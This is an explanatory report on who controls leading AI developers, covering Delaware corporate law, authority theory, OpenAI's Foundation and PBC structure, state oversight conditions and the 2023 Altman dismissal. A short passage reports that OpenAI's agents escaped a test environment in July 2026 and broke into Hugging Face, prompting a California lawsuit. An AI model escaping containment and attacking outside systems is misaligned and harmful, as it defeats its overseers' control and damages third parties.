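# Who controls the leading AI developers, on paper and in practice

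## What it means to control a company, in law and in practice

The best-known companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, and in China DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Each has legal documents (a charter, bylaws, share terms, sometimes a trust agreement) that determine who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who can change the documents. Whoever holds those rights has formal control. De facto control is the ability to decide what the company does, with or without the legal right. The same people usually have both, but when they don't, anyone who reads only the documents will be wrong about who is in charge.

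### Shareholders, directors and executives

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law makes a good example. Shareholders vote their shares to elect the directors, who act together as a board. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's "business and affairs" or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board picks the officers, above all the chief executive, who run the company from day to day on authority that the board has delegated and can withdraw. But section 142 also lets the bylaws (a company's internal rulebook) set how officers are chosen, so a company can adopt a special rule for choosing its chief executive.

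Shareholders do not manage the company. The law textbook Open Casebook describes the belief that they do as a common misunderstanding, and adds that every American state has its own equivalent of section 141. Shareholders do vote on a few large matters. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's approval. They cannot give a director orders, even one they put on the board, because directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and all its stockholders. But shareholders can replace directors, and holders of a majority of the votes may normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason.

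That power has two exceptions that matter for AI companies. First, some boards are staggered, meaning that the directors fall into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can remove these directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, and someone who buys most of the votes may need two annual meetings to win a majority of a board with three groups. Second, if one class of shares elects certain directors separately, only that class can remove them without cause, however many votes the other shareholders have.

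A few directors can act for the whole board. By default, Delaware law requires a majority of the board for a quorum and a majority of those present for a decision, so on a board of nine, five directors can meet and three can carry the vote. The bylaws may lower the quorum to a third of the board, in which case three directors could meet and two could carry the vote. But acting without a meeting requires every director's consent.

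### Share classes, controlled companies, subsidiaries and public benefit corporations

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. If the founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million shares with one vote each, the founders own 10% of the company but have about 53% of the votes. Shares with extra votes, like the founders', are called supervoting shares. A class, even one with a single share, can also carry an appointment right, which is the right to elect and remove some or all of the directors.

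A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group elects a majority of the directors. If the founders in the example above listed their company in New York, it would be a controlled company, and the stock exchanges would excuse it from some governance rules, including the rule that most directors must be independent. Delaware law uses a wider category, "controlling stockholder", to police deals between a company and its dominant shareholder. Someone with only a third of the votes can be a controlling stockholder if they also have managerial authority and the two together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A chief executive with 35% of the votes might therefore qualify, while a pension fund with the same share and no role in management would not.

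A wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, its parent company. If a carmaker owns all of a battery firm, the carmaker's executives can vote those shares to replace the battery firm's whole board quickly. The subsidiary's directors still have legal powers of their own, but they keep their seats only as long as the parent allows.

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. A drug company's charter, for instance, might name access to medicines in poor countries, and its board could then sell there at a loss without having to show that shareholders would eventually gain. By contrast, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's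 interests only so far as doing so advances those of shareholders, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

The balancing duty does not bind a board very much, on the text of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. A director satisfies the balancing duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Because $2 million is a tiny stake in the largest AI companies, many investors could bring a case, though winning one looks much harder.

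The first court ruling on the subject is consistent with this. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, dismissed claims against a PBC's special committee over a financing that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors selling an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Cook held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even in a sale. They read the decision as giving informed and disinterested PBC directors "significant protection and flexibility".

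The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors more room but doesn't determine who the directors are. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), argues that benefit corporations rest on statements of purpose, duties and disclosure, which a company can treat as a pretext, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust address "who has power over decisions and power over who those decision-makers are". That seems right, though it understates the legal protection a PBC gives a board that wants to be cautious.

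Companies can also easily give up benefit corporation status. In 2020, Delaware dropped its special supermajority vote for adopting or leaving the status, according to the law firm Cooley. In Nevada, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

### Why the person with the right to decide often does not

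*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These correspond closely to formal and de facto control. The paper explains the gap between them by differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she holds back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

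The model behind this has a superior (a board, say) and a subordinate (a chief executive) who must choose one project out of several that look alike at first. Some would be disastrous. The superior's favourite project would earn her $B$. The subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit $b$, and would earn her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Each spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability $E$, at a cost $g_P(E)$, and the subordinate with probability $e$. Her expected payoff is

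$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers the cases in which only he is informed. She approves whatever he proposes in those cases, because his choice is worth something to her and choosing without information could leave her with one of the disastrous options. He therefore has real authority over a share $(1-E)e$ of all decisions, without any formal right. She overrules him only when she is informed and prefers a different option.

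Why would a sensible board not simply learn more? Partly because learning is costly, and partly because a subordinate who expects to lose the argument stops doing the work. In the model his effort falls as hers rises, so a superior may do better knowing less. Several other conditions also push real authority downward:

- A superior who oversees many things has little time for each. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.
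- Urgency shortens the investigation, and the superior is more likely to approve unchecked.
- Several superiors who share the gains each have less reason to investigate, and if their aims differ the subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other.

Reversing a decision can also do damage in itself. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets a project start without her approval and can stop it later at a loss. She stops it only when she would lose more by letting it continue. Removing a chief executive fits this pattern well, since a board may dislike many of his decisions but think none of them justifies the upheaval.

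Their basic model leaves out an important source of control, the loyalty of staff. The subordinate in it has no need to threaten to leave, and he cannot take the staff with him, as Sam Altman might have done in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him and he returned about a week later. People are a large part of what an AI developer has, so de facto control can rest on loyalty as well as on knowledge.

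### Ownership, influence and obstruction

Shareholders own part of a company's value but may not control the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' joint company, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. An investor who bought every share offered to the public would still not control general shareholder votes or the choice of most directors.

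Influence is weaker than control. A respected chief scientist or a large customer may change a chief executive's mind, but if the chief executive stops listening, neither can do anything more within the rules. The power to obstruct works even against a determined opponent, but it can only block decisions. A bank whose consent a company needs to sell a factory can stop the sale but cannot make the company build another factory. Someone with enough of this power can look like a controller for a while, especially when the company badly needs something that requires their consent.

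### Four questions, and what counts as an answer

The same four questions apply to every developer:

1. Who appoints and removes the directors?
2. Who can dismiss the chief executive?
3. Who can change the charter?
4. Who decides whether to train a model further, release it or withhold it?

Within one company, different people can hold the power to appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive, amend the charter and decide whether to release a model. The power to appoint directors does not bring the power to dismiss the chief executive if the bylaws take that decision away from the board. The power to amend the charter matters because a right to appoint directors lasts only as long as the clause that grants it. In Delaware, a charter amendment ordinarily needs a proposal from the board and then a majority of the shareholders' votes, so neither can act alone. Company law has no special rule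 for release decisions. They fall under the board's general power to manage, which the executives exercise in practice, unless the company has set up its own procedure. Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law allows a board to pass most of its powers to a committee, which may consist of one director.

A company's legal documents show who controls it on paper, but establishing who controls it in practice requires evidence of how people acted. The best evidence comes from contested decisions, because when a board and a chief executive want different things, the outcome shows who prevailed. Reversed decisions are nearly as useful if the record also shows who forced the reversal and how. Testimony can reveal who knew of a decision beforehand and whose approval people thought they needed, but witnesses often have a stake in the story, and a sworn account deserves more weight than an anonymous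 one in the press. Departures are the weakest evidence, since an engineer may leave just for a better offer, although a director's resignation days after losing a vote does reveal something about the board.

If a board never overrules its chief executive, that is weak evidence of who controls the company. The board may know too little to object, or it may agree with him. It may be saving its authority for important matters, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. The chief executive may also drop plans he expects the board to reject, and Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overrulings needs correcting for this self-censorship.

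Counting how often a board overrules its chief executive can be badly misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chief executives of two companies each bring a well-founded proposal on nine decisions in ten. One board understands a tenth of the decisions well enough to have its own view, and disagrees with 40% of the proposals it understands. The other understands eight-tenths and disagrees with 5%. Both boards overrule their chief executive in 3.6% of decisions, yet by the $(1-E)e$ measure the first chief executive has real authority over 81% of decisions and the second over 18%.

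### The developers

The Future of Life Institute's comparison supplies most of the legal forms below.

| Developer | Legal form | Parent | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group PBC) | No ordinary parent; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | None | Dario Amodei |
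| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company, listed | None | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | For-profit company; a benefit corporation until May 2024 | SpaceX | Elon Musk, as chief executive of SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | Google, which belongs to Alphabet | Demis Hassabis |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | None; affiliated with the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | None | Zhang Peng |
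| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | Alibaba Group | Eddie Wu |

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, though older accounts treat it as a separate company. A Nevada filing completed the merger on February 2, 2026, and public records name SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026). A managing member is an owner who also runs the business, so the four questions about xAI are really about SpaceX. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a Texas corporation.

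Ownership may shift again. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI is preparing to list in 2027, as the technology commentator Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). By late November SpaceX was also negotiating a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, which would put xAI inside an even larger company.

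## A nonprofit that appoints the board: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, and Microsoft, which appoints no directors, owned about 27%. OpenAI had first proposed a quite different structure and settled on this one only after a long negotiation with two state governments.

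OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, investors' profits were capped, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which criticizes the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care, with no more power over the company than any minority shareholder. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings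 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. On October 28, 2025, it completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old ownership interests for shares in OpenAI Group PBC and removed the profit caps.

### From the Foundation to the chief executive

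Authority passes down in four steps:

1. The Foundation's own directors govern the Foundation. OpenAI (2017) registered with California as a non-stock corporation, so it has no shareholders who could vote those directors out.
2. The Foundation holds the company's Class N common stock, a special class that carries rights over the board.
3. Through that stock, the Foundation's directors have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and they can also remove them.
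4. The company's directors manage OpenAI Group PBC and, under the ordinary Delaware rule, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Foundation therefore cannot dismiss Altman directly. Its directors would have to persuade the company's board to do it, or replace that board with people who would. Under the older structure, the nonprofit's board could dismiss him itself, as it did in November 2023.

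Shares outside Class N carry a claim on the company's value and some votes, but no right to appoint directors. Microsoft therefore cannot appoint a director with its 27% stake (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). Its leverage comes from contracts, such as those giving it rights to OpenAI's research methods (Fortune, 2025).

The Foundation can also veto some of the company's decisions. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit, the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create other shares that vote on directors, or alter its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.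 The rule on new voting shares exempts Class B shares that the company issues in an acquisition, which suggests that Class B carries some vote on directors, probably a vote to remove them.

The Foundation has all these rights only while it keeps its Class N stock, and under the memorandum its board alone decides whether to give that stock up.

### The stakes, and the vote to remove a director

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it’s full of* (2025). A tax filing shows that by the end of that year it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, a total of $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The rights are presumably the warrant that OpenAI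 gave the Foundation in the recapitalization, which brings it extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The October 2025 percentages seem to be the latest public ones. If OpenAI has sold new shares since, the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen. That would not affect its right to appoint directors, but it would give the Foundation less weight in a vote to remove one.

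The Foundation can remove a company director at any time. Shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the charter, but those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share and the stakes of October 2025, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes, so they would need nine in ten of those votes to remove a director without the Foundation. They would also need Microsoft's support, since the rest of them hold only 47%. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, five in six of the other shareholders' votes would be enough.

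If investors voted directors out, the Foundation would choose their replacements. *Not For Private Gain* still counts the vote as a weakness, because investors could use it against directors who put the mission ahead of returns.

### What the attorneys general required

A state attorney general can go to court on behalf of a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to Jennings's office. This power gave Jennings and Bonta standing to oppose the recapitalization. Both agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that overlap heavily. Bonta's are in the memorandum of October 27, 2025. Jennings attached hers to a Statement of No Objection, which she announced the next day.

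On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest, whereas PBC directors usually have a duty to balance these. The directors may weigh revenue when they set the price of a subscription, but not when they decide whether to hold back a model that can break into computer networks. The condition partly addressed an objection in Not For Private Gain to the May 2025 plan, under which directors would have had no overriding duty to the mission unless the company wrote one into its charter.

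But it isn't clear where safety ends and ordinary business begins, or whether speeding up a training run because a rival is ahead would count as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in its September update that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The coalition had earlier regretted that the duty does not expressly cover matters such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety practices for model development and deployment across the whole enterprise, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. To make this binding on the company, the memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security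 actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what needs the committee's approval.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors receive, including any additional safety information. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on both boards.

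Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

The last group of conditions requires notice. The Foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general may hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. Jennings gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The California list does not include the Foundation giving up its Class N stock, though that would probably count as a change of control.

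### Who can enforce the conditions

The table shows who could act on each condition. The entries for the courts are based on the memorandum and on general Delaware and charity law, and no judge has yet ruled on these points.

| Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N stock; either attorney general, if the Foundation's directors betray their duties in giving the right away |
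| Only the mission counts on safety | The Foundation, by replacing directors or suing them; probably other shareholders; the attorneys general, against the Foundation if it tolerates a breach |
| The committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general, if the committee holds back for commercial reasons |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general |
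| Advance notice of changes | The attorneys general |

Investors have little reason to sue a company for being too bold, so in practice enforcement falls to the Foundation or a state. California has the clearer route, since the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone. But only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it, and users, employees and rival companies have no rights under it. The attorney general gets notice of a change but has no veto. To stop a change, Bonta would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors were breaking the agreement or failing in their duties to the charity.

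### Counting the two boards

The Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors being willing to use it against the company's directors. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year. The nine include Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board.

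The nonprofit's board has 11 members, so six votes make a majority. Nine of the members, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need four of the nine to vote against a board they sit on. The nine can carry any ordinary vote without the other two. Altman has a vote on the nonprofit's board, which appoints the company directors who supervise him.

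Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline for the second Foundation-only director. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) reports that he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published the day he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having published that on his first day, he probably won't defer to management out of habit, but he has only one vote in 11.

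His appointment meets Jennings's condition, which asked for two directors outside the company's board, counting the committee's chair. The California wording differs slightly, calling for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. That could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI had said in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would "transition" off the company's board. Instead it added a new person, so the number of overlapping directors did not fall. The number rose in July 2026 with the appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards.

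The overlap extends beyond the directors. A deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating subsidiaries signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on keeping their two sets of duties separate, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

### Whether the Foundation's control is real

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Some evidence has since emerged from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This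 is decent evidence that the committee can hold up a release, since it is sworn testimony from the person who runs it. But it doesn't establish when or why the delays happened, or, because nobody resisted, whether the committee would have prevailed if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

The committee has few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. At the same trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation has the power to overrule the company on safety. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that overseers in this position, with little time to investigate, end up approving what they are shown.

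The events of July 2026 are consistent with this worry but do not resolve it. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm occurred during testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee's responsibilities include overseeing development, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain agents.

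The Foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a release, since nearly all its wealth is OpenAI equity and a halt could reduce it. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed. The overlapping directors also have interests of their own. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Vélez and Vince head companies that buy from OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who is independent, and if that only means not working for OpenAI, every director except Altman qualifies.

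OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a wholly separate board would depend on the company for nearly all its information and would probably rubber-stamp more decisions. The two observer seats look like a sensible compromise, since Kolter and Christiano hear what the company's directors hear without sharing responsibility for its results. However, two seats out of 11 are too few to outvote the other members.

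The other defence is that the alternative was worse. Not For Private Gain, which still regards the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, called it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Its comparison runs roughly as follows:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions |
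| Mission above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Financial stake | About 2%, plus profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit lost its direct management of the business and its claim to govern AGI, but it kept far more power than OpenAI had planned to leave it. Its position therefore looks weak compared with what it had before and strong compared with that plan.

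State oversight is the part of the defence that depends least on the nine overlapping directors. Bonta's office can meet the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. In November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies of any structure. The suit therefore shows that California is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it gives less evidence of how well the memorandum works.

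Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the regular meetings did not give his office the information it needed. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit also puts Bonta in an awkward position, because any penalty the Foundation pays would come out of charitable assets that his office has a duty to protect.

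### Listing documents and charter changes

Nothing public suggests that the Foundation's rights have changed. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the recapitalization, and no later report of one has surfaced. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO, opening the door to a*), and press coverage up to early December mentions no public prospectus. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on November 4 that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

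A listing would not by itself change the Class N stock. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to weaken the appointment right by amending the charter, and the Foundation would first have to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice. If the Foundation keeps the right, OpenAI will presumably be a controlled company, exempt from the stock exchange's rule on independent directors. The memorandum still requires an independent majority, along with audit, compensation and nominating committees made up of independent directors.

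The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right is easier to change than the charter. The Foundation and the company, whose boards share nine members, could amend it between themselves. They would have to send Bonta's office any material amendment promptly, and notify it in advance if the amendment would materially affect the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a stock market listing.

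## Whether a board can dismiss its chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which they still had the power to do directly at that time. By the following Wednesday, he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats. No other leading AI developer has had such a public fight between its board and its chief executive, and most of the participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

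### From the vote to the return

Early in 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three directors then left for unrelated reasons. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority was now four votes, and the bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

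- Friday, November 17: Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. They told Altman minutes beforehand. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day, as did three others, among them the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).
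- Saturday, November 18: Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. That day or the next, by Sutskever's account, they also talked with the leaders of Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.
- Sunday, November 19: Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
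- Monday, November 20: Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, as Good Morning America recounts. Of OpenAI's 770 or so employees, 745 (about 97%) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them.
- Tuesday, November 21: Altman and Microsoft executives discussed candidates for a new board by text message. That night OpenAI announced his return under a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

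### Why the directors acted

Toner testified that no single event caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and of doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley had joined the board believing that its structure could resist investors, but the structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Aghion and Tirole's model centers on this gap in information.

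The directors got around this by relying on two of Altman's colleagues. At the directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

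Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that much of the memo was second-hand. It claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, over similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. The memo also accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether the review had taken place. The memo suggested people the directors could interview, but he knew of no director who had interviewed them. He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

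Murati filled part of that gap in May 2026, when she testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The central accusation no longer depends on Sutskever's retelling. Altman denies it. He told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board, and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

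The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but never a full report. WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had stated its reasons accurately. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but quickly and without making a full inquiry, warning important outsiders or hearing Altman's side. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

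It is still disputed whether safety contributed to the dismissal. WilmerHale's finding seems to rule it out, but the memo's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a safety review, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a board can lose confidence in what its chief executive says about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

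Each witness also has something at stake. Altman and Microsoft were defendants in Musk's suit, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own votes. Sutskever held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, and he runs a rival laboratory. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*), but those claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

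### What undid a lawful decision

Nobody had a legal right to reverse the vote. Four pressures made the directors reverse it themselves.

Of the pressures on the board to reinstate Altman, the staff's threat to leave came closest to being enough on its own. If they had left, OpenAI would have kept its models, contracts and computers but had almost nobody to run them. According to Sutskever, executives told the directors in a meeting after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and according to CBS News he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

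The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman. With him and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have outvoted Sutskever and let the staff leave. The staff's threat worked because enough directors preferred keeping the company together under Altman to losing its employees.

The 745 signatories also did not all sign out of personal loyalty to Altman. According to a press report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Others may have signed for money, or because nearly everyone around them had.

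Microsoft's readiness to hire OpenAI's staff gave them somewhere to go together. Without the staff's threat to leave, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and a few researchers who had already resigned, which would have hurt OpenAI but left most of its staff in place. The threat might well have worked without Microsoft, since rivals would have hired most of the staff, but each employee would have had to trust hundreds of others to quit without a shared destination. McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many leading researchers would have followed Altman if he had stayed at Microsoft.

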